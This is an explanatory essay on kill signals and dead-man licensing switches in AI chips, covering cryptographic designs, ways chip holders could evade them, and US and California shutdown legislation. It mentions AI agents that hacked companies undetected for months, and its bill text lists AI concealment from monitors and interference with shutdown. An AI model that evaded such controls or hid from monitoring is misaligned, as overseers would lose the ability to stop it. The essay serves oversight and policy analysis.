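# Kill signals and dead-man switches in AI chips

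## Two ways to make a chip stop

AI chips are specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. A manufacturer can build such a chip so that someone other than its owner can stop it, even years after the sale. Researchers have proposed this mainly to make smuggled or stolen chips useless and to halt AI systems that turn out to be dangerous. The proposals take two basic forms. A kill signal is an authenticated message that makes a running chip stop. A dead-man switch stops a chip unless the chip keeps receiving fresh authorization.

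Railways use both methods. In Britain, a driver or signaller who learns of an accident or an obstruction can make an emergency call over the train radio. *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), a module of the national Rule Book, requires every driver who receives the call to stop the train immediately and listen to the message. A train that receives no call carries on. The second method uses a handle that the driver has to hold down. On Manchester's trams, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 06/2020 Deansgate-Castlefield* (2020), releasing the handle sounds an alarm, and the tram automatically brakes hard unless the driver presses the handle down again within four seconds. The handle is meant to stop the tram when the driver has collapsed and can't call anybody, but it doesn't help if the driver loses awareness while still pressing it.

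The two devices respond differently when equipment fails. If a train's radio breaks down, emergency calls can't get through, and the failure itself doesn't stop the train. According to *GSM-R Failure*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, a train whose radio fails mid-journey may stay in service for up to 75 miles. When a tram driver lets go of the handle, the brakes come on after four seconds.

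### What silence means

When no messages arrive, a kill-signal chip keeps running and a dead-man chip stops. Messages can fail to arrive for many reasons. The authorizer, who holds the keys that sign them, may have nothing to order. A cable may have been cut, a server may have crashed, or the chip's owner may be blocking the messages. The chip can't tell these causes apart, so its designer has to choose in advance one response to all of them.

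That decision also determines who has to get the message to the chip. To use a kill signal, the authorizer must find the chip and get a message to it, perhaps against the owner's wishes. With a dead-man switch, the owner needs the message and will make an effort to get it. Petrie (2025) chose a dead-man design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because he saw no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown locations.

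The authorization is usually a license, a cryptographically signed message that lets a particular chip run for a stated time or amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the example of a license for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days. The chip subtracts each cycle from the allowance and halts at zero unless it has another license to load. This is called offline licensing because the chip checks the license itself and needs no live connection to the authorizer. The owner of a disconnected machine could request licenses by email and transfer them on a storage device.

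### Two kinds of error

A stopping mechanism can go wrong in two directions.

| | The chip stops | The chip keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authorizer has decided that it should stop | Correct stop | **Failure to stop** |
| Nobody entitled to stop it wants it stopped | **False stop** | Normal running |

Safety engineers know both errors from the systems that shut down refineries and chemical plants, and they call a false stop a nuisance trip or a spurious trip. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* gives the example of a relay that pops open for no reason and shuts down a plant with nothing wrong. Another textbook, *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, explains that how most equipment fails is of little interest compared with whether it works, but in a protective system it matters a great deal whether a broken part causes a false trip or prevents the protection from acting.

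Whether a broken part causes a failure to stop or a false stop depends largely on the chip's default. If the link to the authorizer goes down, a kill-signal chip keeps running and fails to stop if the authorizer orders it to. A dead-man chip runs until it has used up its license, then makes a false stop. If the circuit that checks signatures breaks, a kill-signal chip can no longer verify an order to stop, and a dead-man chip can no longer verify permission to run. The owner of a dead-man chip soon notices a fault because the chip stops. A broken receiver in a kill-signal chip doesn't affect normal operation, so unless the authorizer tests it, the fault may go unnoticed until someone sends the order to stop.

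These are tendencies, and each design can also fail the other way. A kill-signal chip makes a false stop if the authorizer sends the order to the wrong batch of chips. A dead-man chip fails to stop if the meter that counts its work sticks, or if the part that halts it jams. (An owner might arrange either on purpose, and Petrie lists both among the possible attacks.)

### Safe for whom

Engineers would call the dead-man design fail-safe, but the term has a limited meaning. NIST's *fail safe*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines it as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified things, such as data, property and life, when a failure occurs. Somebody therefore has to choose what the system protects, and the entry adds that the failure might still compromise security. Under a stricter definition in an ISO technical report, which IADC Lexicon's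 *Safe Failure* reproduces for the drilling industry, a failure is safe only with regard to a given safety function, and the concept is irrelevant to a part sitting on a shelf.

*Safe failure*, a definition from the safety consultancy exida, includes the case of a system that calls for a shutdown when there is no hazard, whatever the consequences. *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that nothing about such a nuisance trip is safe, and that many engineers dislike the term "safe failure" for that reason.

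Whether it is safe to stop an AI chip depends on what the chip is doing. If a smuggler is using it, stopping it is safe by almost any standard. If it is one of thousands training a model for a lawful owner, the owner loses money and some work. If a hospital or a power company relies on the model it is running, a stop could hurt people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill about shutting down the most powerful AI systems, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether operations that depend on the system could move to a backup or an earlier version.

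The railway's 75 miles came from the same worry. RSSB found that taking a train with a dead radio out of service isn't always the safest choice, because cancellations crowd stations, and crowding leads to slips, trips and accidents at the platform edge. A working group of regulators, companies and unions spent about six months comparing those risks with the added risk of a train accident. It concluded that a train with a known radio fault should generally not enter service, but that one already running could continue for a while.

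Security engineers have a separate term, fail secure, for a system that stays secure when it breaks, even if that causes other problems. A dead-man chip fits that description better, because its default prevents unauthorized computing but doesn't ensure that stopping is harmless.

### Signatures, nonces and counters

Both designs need a chip that can distinguish a genuine message from a fake, and both would use much the same tools.

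The first is the public-key signature. The authorizer keeps a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't compute a signature for a new message. The chip needs only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart won't find the private key inside. If an owner edits a license to raise the number of cycles, the signature no longer fits and the chip rejects the license. Someone who steals the private key for kill signals can stop other people's chips, while someone who steals the one for licenses can keep chips running indefinitely.

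A signature proves who wrote a message, but not that the message is new. An owner with one genuine license could load it repeatedly, and an enemy who had recorded a genuine kill signal could resend it after the authorizer had allowed the chip to restart. Cryptographers call this a replay attack.

One defense is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a random number and sends it with its request, the authorizer signs a license valid only for that number, and the chip rejects any license for a different number. Petrie's 2025 design proposes 128-bit nonces, and he estimates the chance that a new one would match any of the trillions already used at roughly 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Because the chip has to send something first, the method suits licensing, where the owner wants an answer, but is awkward for a kill signal, which has to work on a chip that has requested nothing.

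The other defense is a counter that only goes up. Each message carries a serial number, and the chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message that doesn't exceed it. The stored number has to be in memory that the owner can't return to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner could copy its contents before using a license and restore them afterwards. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links in the chip that can't be restored once blown. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, which limits how many licenses it can accept in its lifetime and pushes the authorizer to issue fewer, longer ones.

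In the version that would be quickest to deploy, these checks run in firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip. An owner who could replace the firmware could leave the checks out, so the chip needs secure boot, which verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before the chip starts. Firmware from before the checks existed also carries a genuine signature, so the chip needs rollback protection too. This uses another counter that only goes up and records the oldest version the chip may run. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features, which is why Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update might add licensing within a year, even to chips customers had already bought.

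He also points out that a single signed release with an exploitable bug stays usable on every chip whose counter hasn't moved past it. His later design instead builds the checks into the circuitry, using thousands of security blocks. Each block is a small circuit that disables an essential function of the chip unless the block holds valid authorization.

### What people call a kill switch

In ordinary use, "kill switch" covers all of this and much more. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term for anything that lets an organization rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to harm, including disconnecting a chip, cutting the power to a data center and blocking a network address. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI providers to maintain the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut systems down on order. It would not require a stopping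 mechanism in chips, and it has no rule for what a system should do when no order comes.

Writers on chips, however, often use "kill switch" for dead-man designs, which are close to the opposite of what the phrase suggests. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips should need an operating license that their users renew periodically. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls this "the proposed ultimate kill switch". PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* uses the term for hardware that slows down or stops when its license expires. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* applies it to the CNAS proposal and to offline licensing as RAND, another think tank, had described it.

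Supporters use gentler terms, but these are no more precise. Petrie calls his 2025 design an "off-switch", although his paper describes a dead-man's switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button". Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Scientific American that chips could contain a kill signal, "or rather a keep-alive signal that can be cut" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

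The label "kill switch" has political consequences. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill requiring companies to verify where their chips are, replies that the bill forbids all three. Neither makes clear whether a chip with an expiring license contains a kill switch.

Castro's usage is easy to defend, since an authorizer can stop a licensed chip by declining to renew its license. Petrie counts this as an advantage because regulators who discovered a dangerous capability could withdraw the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". For the owner, a refused renewal is a kill command that takes effect when the current license expires. The two designs then differ only in that delay and in whether the chip keeps running by default when it receives no signal.

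The cutoff delay, the time between the decision to stop a chip and the moment it stops, can be short. Nitzberg imagines a chip that needs a message every minute to keep operating. Its cutoff delay would be a minute at most, and while the network worked it would behave much like a chip with a kill signal. But it would also stop whenever the network failed for more than a minute. Petrie would have licenses last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. A chip that has just loaded a six-day license can lose contact with the authorizer for six days without stopping, but it can also run for six days after the authorizer has decided to stop it, and for longer if the owner has saved up licenses.

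## The case for stopping chips by command

An authorizer with a kill signal doesn't have to wait for a license to run out, because the chip stops once the message reaches it. This speed is the main attraction for people who worry about an AI system that is already doing harm. A model that is breaking into other companies' computers could do a lot of damage in the six days that might remain on Petrie's example license.

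The authorizer can also address a command to one chip, or to all the chips in one building, while everyone else's chips keep running. It can refuse license renewals chip by chip too, but that works more slowly. Until somebody sends a command, the mechanism is almost no burden to the owner. There are no licenses to request, load or store, and a server crash at the authorizer's end doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

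Kill signals also leave the decision to a person, whereas a dead-man chip can stop without anybody having judged that it should. A working kill-signal chip stops only after an order, and whoever gives the order can first ask whether the chip belongs to a smuggler or runs a model that a hospital relies on. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, one supporter of the bill urges Congress to "ensure that humans remain the ones who can say stop". Another expects that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them into higher-stakes markets.

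These arguments would apply equally to a switch in software. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, gives a reason to put the switch in the chip. Software safeguards run in the same layer of the system as the model they restrain, so a capable enough adversary could get around them. A circuit that software can't address would be harder to bypass.

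The case assumes that somebody will notice the danger, that the authorizer will know which chips are involved and be able to reach them, and that the part of the chip that receives the command will carry it out.

### One command, step by step

Suppose a model running on a few thousand chips in one data center starts attacking outside computers, and each chip can receive a kill signal.

Someone first has to detect the attack, which may take longer than all the later steps. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". A kill signal would have been useless during those months because nobody knew about the attacks. Licensing would not have helped either, since an authorizer who is unaware of an attack keeps renewing licenses.

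Then someone has to decide what to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) list what that person needs to find out: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive measure to halt it is, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. An authorizer who keeps an up-to-date register of chips and sites could settle some of this beforehand, but can only establish where the incident is coming from once it has begun.

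After the decision, the authorizer writes a stop command that identifies the chips and has a higher serial number than any earlier command, then signs it with the private key. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but a careful authorizer would probably keep the key disconnected from any network and require several people to use it together, because anyone who stole it could stop chips everywhere. Those precautions could add minutes or hours.

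Delivering a stop command is easy if the data center's operator cooperates, since the operator already has a network for managing the machines. If the chips were smuggled, the authorizer may not know where to send the command, and the smuggler has a strong incentive to block it.

When the message arrives, the chip checks the signature, the address and the serial number. If any check fails, the chip ignores the message and keeps running.

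The chip then halts, which it might do by finishing its current calculation and starting no others, slowing to a small fraction of its normal speed, or cutting off the clock that drives its circuits. The effects may spread further than the authorizer intended. When thousands of chips train a model together, each regularly waits for results from the others, so stopping a few can stall the whole run until the operator works around them. The operator also loses any work done since the chips last saved their progress.

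Finally, the authorizer needs confirmation that the chip has stopped. The chip could send back a signed report, but only if some small part of it keeps running. If no report arrives, the authorizer can't tell whether the command was lost, the chip failed to act on it, or the chip stopped and the report was lost. The authorizer can send the command again, but may eventually have to send an inspector.

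A kill signal shortens the cutoff delay, but not the time people take to notice an attack and decide to stop the chips. Stopping the chips the same afternoon instead of six days later could greatly reduce the harm if people notice the attack within an hour, but those six days add much less to the harm if the attack has already been going on for three months.

### Forzani's circuit

Forzani designed the on-chip part of this sequence. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger. A small module on the chip authenticates the trigger, then disables or slows the chip's computing. The module has no software interface that a program could use to bypass it.

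The module authenticates the trigger with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard scheme that also protects web traffic. ChaCha20 encrypts the message, and Poly1305 computes a 16-byte tag from the encrypted message and a secret key. The module holds the same key, so it computes its own tag and compares it with the one it received. If anyone has altered even one bit of the trigger, the tags almost certainly won't match. The module also keeps a counter to defend against replay attacks.

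In Forzani's design the chip and the monitor share a secret key, unlike the public-key signatures described earlier, where the chip stores nothing secret. Anyone who extracted the key from the chip could write valid commands. However, a shared key makes the calculations much simpler, which keeps the circuit small and fast. Forzani found that authenticating a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly 0.7 millionths of a second on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The cryptographic module takes up less than one millionth of a GPU's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits.

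Forzani built the module into two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and verified it at register-transfer level, a description of the circuit detailed enough to simulate cycle by cycle before manufacture. The module accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones, and switched the chip's state as intended.

So the logic works, and neither silicon area nor delay is a serious objection to a chip that obeys commands. But the verification didn't involve a manufactured chip or a processor as large and complex as those AI companies use. Checking the circuit's logic also can't establish whether the stored key would withstand an attacker with laboratory equipment, or how an authorizer would manage separate keys for millions of chips.

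The design also does not specify whether the monitor is a person or a program. If it is a person, every stop has to wait for that person to act. If it is a program that watches for dangerous behavior, the chip could stop almost as soon as the program raised an alarm, but a false alarm would stop it just as quickly, with no human judgment in between. An authorizer who wants the fastest possible stop therefore has to give up some of the human control that supporters of commands value.

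### A law built on commands

The AI Kill Switch Act would write the same sequence into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

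The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at U.S. cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users, shut it down, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives bill includes:

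- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The department must then verify this itself, by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic means.

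In this scheme the order goes to the company's managers instead of the chip, and the threat of fines is meant to make them obey. Most violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the larger fine is nearly fifteen times what the system earns in a day. For one that earns a hundred times as much, it is about a seventh of a day's revenue, so such a company might decide to pay the fine while it contested the order.

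Under the bill, the company can contest the order quickly. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill is weaker at the start of the sequence. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so unless the Secretary heard about it some other way, the order could come more than two weeks after the company knew. The bill also doesn't require any mechanism in chips, so a company could meet its duties entirely with software, the arrangement Forzani considers vulnerable.

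Some systems would fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the definition excludes incidents during structured testing and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it. Lieu has also said, in an article on his office's website, that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a company has released such a model, it can't switch off the copies. A command to the chips could still stop them, if the authorizer knew which chips were running them.

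In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among recent proposals for AI kill switches.

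### California's proposal

Newsom's order of September 18 gave California officials until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including a requirement for a "kill switch" on frontier models, the most capable ones. An independent organization would continually check that the switch worked. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a similar idea two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

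Regular checks of this kind would also expose a broken receiver in a kill-signal chip. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, one of four experts whom Newsom appointed to advise on the recommendations, who counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

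The recommendations released on November 18 would require companies to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

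None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". Congress could also limit what states require of AI developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar new state requirements for third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal ones.

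If both the federal bill and California's proposal became law, either government could send a company a shutdown order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would give such orders, what they would shut off, and when they would be justified. The federal bill does specify who would give its own orders, and its list of covered incidents partly indicates when they would be justified, but it leaves what to shut off largely to the Secretary's judgment.

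### Other places to stop a system

An official who has decided to stop an AI system may have several ways to do it. Feldgoise and colleagues sort them into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the switch, who need not own the technology or have developed it. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many.

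Which level is best depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can cut off that customer's access and leave the chips running. An agent that has escaped its developer's systems without the developer noticing is much harder to stop, and Feldgoise and colleagues think stopping it might take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. They also warn that broader measures do more collateral damage.

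The blunt alternative to a command is to cut the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. Officials might have trouble finding the hardware, and it would be unclear who has the legal power to act. Even a successful cut might achieve little, because data centers can run on their own backup power, as they did in two recent events after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues expect officials to want a power cut most when the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware they can identify. If the company wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

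Probably the best practical argument for putting the switch in the chip is that a chip that obeys a stop command stops whether its power comes from the grid or from a diesel generator. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A kill signal offers a way to carry it out, but it doesn't solve the other problems they identify. Somebody still has to find the right chips and have the legal authority to stop them.

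### Machines disabled from a distance

Sellers of other expensive machines already have this kind of control. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

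All three premises held in that case. The dealer could hardly miss the theft, knew exactly which machines were gone and could track them by GPS, and the machines locked on command. The thieves also had little reason to expect a remote lock before they moved the machines. AI chip smugglers, however, would know about a kill signal from the published designs and could keep the chips off any outside network from the start. CNN's source believed that the thieves had since found consultants to help them bypass the locks, and that they could still make some money from spare parts if that failed.

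The other well-known example is closer to AI chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the machines it had supplied to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, including those used for AI. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the capability, so this example is weaker evidence than the harvesters. But ASML could also withhold parts for the frequent maintenance the machines need, so they would soon stop working even if an occupier blocked the command.

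## The case for chips that stop unless authorization is renewed

A dead-man chip stops working when its license expires, and only the authorizer can issue a new one. The chip's owner therefore depends on the authorizer much as an occupier of TSMC's factories would depend on ASML for spare parts.

### Chips that no command can reach

Petrie's argument for this design starts with the lack of oversight over many AI chips. Guarding data centers would be the most direct way to control the chips, but commercial pressure and strategic interests put many of them in poorly overseen places, where people can steal them or pass them on.

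A kill signal would have to reach the chip over a connection that the chip's holder controls. The holder can leave the network cable unplugged, since a cluster can train a model without internet access once the data is on site. A radio receiver in the chip wouldn't help, because a metal enclosure blocks radio. The holder can therefore keep the chip running by blocking the signal. If the chip instead stops unless it receives a new signed authorization, the authorizer decides whether it runs, because the holder can't produce the authorizer's signature.

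This reasoning is hard to fault for stolen and smuggled chips, but it is weaker for a data center whose operator would obey an order anyway. It also shows only that a kill signal would fail against a determined holder, not that licensing would succeed. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes how a smuggler got 2,400 AI chips into China through a Malaysian shell company. The company bought them from a reseller and first set them up in a data center in Malaysia to make inspectors think they would stay there. If those chips had needed licenses, the shell company could have kept applying for them and emailed the license files to China.

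The authorizer therefore needs a reason to refuse. CNAS suggests combining licenses with location verification, in which servers at known places exchange short messages with the chip and use the delay to calculate the farthest away it could be. The authorizer could then renew licenses only for chips verified to be in a permitted country. But the test needs a network connection, so requiring it would give up part of the advantage of working offline. Inspections are an alternative. Petrie points out that if an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them without knowing where they had gone.

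Renewal also gives the authorizer regular leverage over owners who have done nothing wrong. The authorizer can withhold a license until the owner installs the latest firmware. CNAS counts this as a benefit because the update may fix a security flaw. With a kill signal, the authorizer could only threaten to stop the chip.

Supporters disagree about whether licensing should also serve as an emergency stop. Petrie wants regulators to be able to withhold licenses if a dangerous capability appears. CNAS values licensing because it is "consistent and predictable to the end user", and does not advocate a power to shut chips down at will. An owner who holds a valid license knows how much more computing the chip will do, whatever the authorizer decides in the meantime.

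### From operating licenses to offline licensing

The idea grew out of export controls. When the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for technical ways to limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and said it might exempt chips with such limits built in. Two think tanks took up the idea in January 2024.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* came first, on January 8, 2024. It proposed putting a security module, a hardened component, on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current operating license, where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator could issue the license, much as a software company issues a product key. CNAS wanted to start with a firmware update for chips exported to countries where diversion was likely. Later chips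 would show visible signs of tampering, and the generation after that would resist it. The report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

RAND's January 18 report used the name "offline licensing", which later writers adopted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that a GPU in RAND's scheme would fall back to 1% of its performance when its license expired, rather than stop altogether. That would leave an honest owner enough to run simple diagnostics. Ten thousand unlicensed chips would do the work of a hundred licensed ones, so a smuggler would gain very little.

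RAND's scheme had three parts: a license that states how much the chip may do, a meter that measures how much it has done, and a throttle that slows or stops it when the license runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described these parts after a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

The authorizer has some choice about what the meter counts and what the throttle restricts. A meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, electricity used, or simply time. Different measures affect different users. Training a large model involves heavy traffic between chips, so a meter on that traffic would use up a big cluster's licenses quickly and hardly affect a researcher with one machine. Electricity use shows only how hard the chip is working.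 The throttle could restrict a single function, such as memory transfers, or all of them. O'Gara and colleagues regard secure boot as an extreme throttle that already exists, because a chip with unauthentic firmware doesn't start.

### The firmware design, step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper set out a procedure for the idea. He wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could deploy quickly, so his license is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the chip's identity, and a license number. The regulator signs all three together.

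He chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which regulators would find easy to write rules about. A chip also tends to have several clocks, and comparing them might reveal tampering with one.

The chip then works as follows.

1. It starts up and verifies its firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key as well.
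2. It looks in its memory for an unused license. The license must name this chip, carry a higher number than any license the chip has used, allow a plausible amount of work (not a negative number, for example) and have a genuine signature.
3. If it finds no such license, it sends an error message requesting more and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the license number as used, then adds the cycles to its meter.
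5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

In step 4, the chip must record the license number before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two and use the license again. Under the numbering rule, a chip that has loaded license 8 can no longer load license 7, so owners have to load licenses in sequence.

On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz) instead of two billion, Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts

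10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or about 6.8 days. A chip that ran continuously for five years would use about 270 of them, and more if it restarted often. If each license blew one eFuse, a chip with fewer to spare would need longer licenses.

Most of the work outside the chip would be clerical. The owner collects its chips' identities and sends them to the regulator, perhaps with details of who will use the chips, where and for what. The regulator signs the licenses, and the manufacturer distributes them from its existing servers. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of the licensing decision because a company worried about bad publicity might be reluctant to refuse a customer. A chip that can store several licenses can switch from one to the next without interrupting the owner's work.

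### Metering work and metering time

Descriptions of offline licensing differ on whether a license expires after a set time or a set amount of computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance? (2026)* describes RAND's licenses as time-limited, while O'Gara and colleagues define a license by the computational work it allows. CNAS accepts either. The choice makes little practical difference for a chip that runs around the clock, but a large one for an idle chip.

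| What the license limits | A chip that is switched on but idle | What the chip needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar time | Loses its license on the set date | A clock that the owner can't stop or set back |
| Clock cycles | Uses up its license while its clock runs, more slowly if the clock slows | A cycle counter |
| Operations performed | Keeps its license indefinitely | Counters on the circuits that do the work |

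An owner can stretch a license for clock cycles by slowing the chip. At a tenth of the speed, the 6.8 days become 68. A license for operations lasts as long as the chip has nothing to do, and an idle chip can carry its allowance past any calendar date. The same goes for a license that the owner hasn't loaded yet. Petrie's example has no expiry date, so a file that an owner saved this year would still work in five years' time. (Petrie suggests making owners prove they have used their old licenses before they receive more.)

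An authorizer who stops issuing licenses for work therefore knows how much computing the chips have left, but not when the last chip will stop. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them with one example license each could perform at most about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, no matter when the owner used them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cap on total computing could be more useful than a shutdown date to someone who fears a forbidden training run, but it would not help someone who wants every chip in a country off by a particular date.

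Measuring the license in calendar time would give that second person what they want, but the chip would have to know the date. A chip can't count days while it's unpowered unless it has a clock with its own battery, and an owner with basic tools could tamper with the battery. The authorizer could send the chip signed messages with the current time, but an owner who wanted to extend a license could block them. Counting work avoids this problem because the chip measures only what it does itself.

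### Thousands of security blocks

The firmware design has one meter and one set of checks, so an attacker who defeats them once has unlocked the chip. Petrie's 2025 design repeats the whole mechanism thousands of times in the circuitry. Each security block runs its own small version of offline licensing:

- The block generates its own nonce, and the owner obtains a license for it from the authorizer.
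- The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
- The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it authorizes, and stops the function it controls at zero.

The function can be simple, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right, as long as the chip can't calculate correctly without it. A chip whose licenses have run out may therefore produce faulty results instead of shutting down cleanly. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the chip, because a few working blocks aren't enough. The circuit that carries nonces and licenses between the blocks and the outside needs little protection, since each block relies only on the signature.

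The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Engineers have already built a circuit that checks this kind of signature with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate treats a share of the transistors as a share of the area, and it leaves out the engineers' time. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks between a chip's other circuits could complicate the layout.

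He also miscalculates how many nonces authorizers might already have licensed. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of 365 days, and gets 36 trillion instead of 3.65 trillion. (His figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses in his area estimate.) With the correct product, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> instead of 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. His conclusion still holds easily, because an attacker who made a block generate a billion nonces a second for five years would have about one chance in 600 million of a match.

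By the same numbers, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. He doesn't calculate this load. The key for signing licenses would be in use day and night, in machines that receive requests from all over the world, whereas the key for a kill signal could be stored in a vault until it was needed. Longer licenses would reduce the load, and so would letting one signature cover many blocks, but in his main design each block needs its own.

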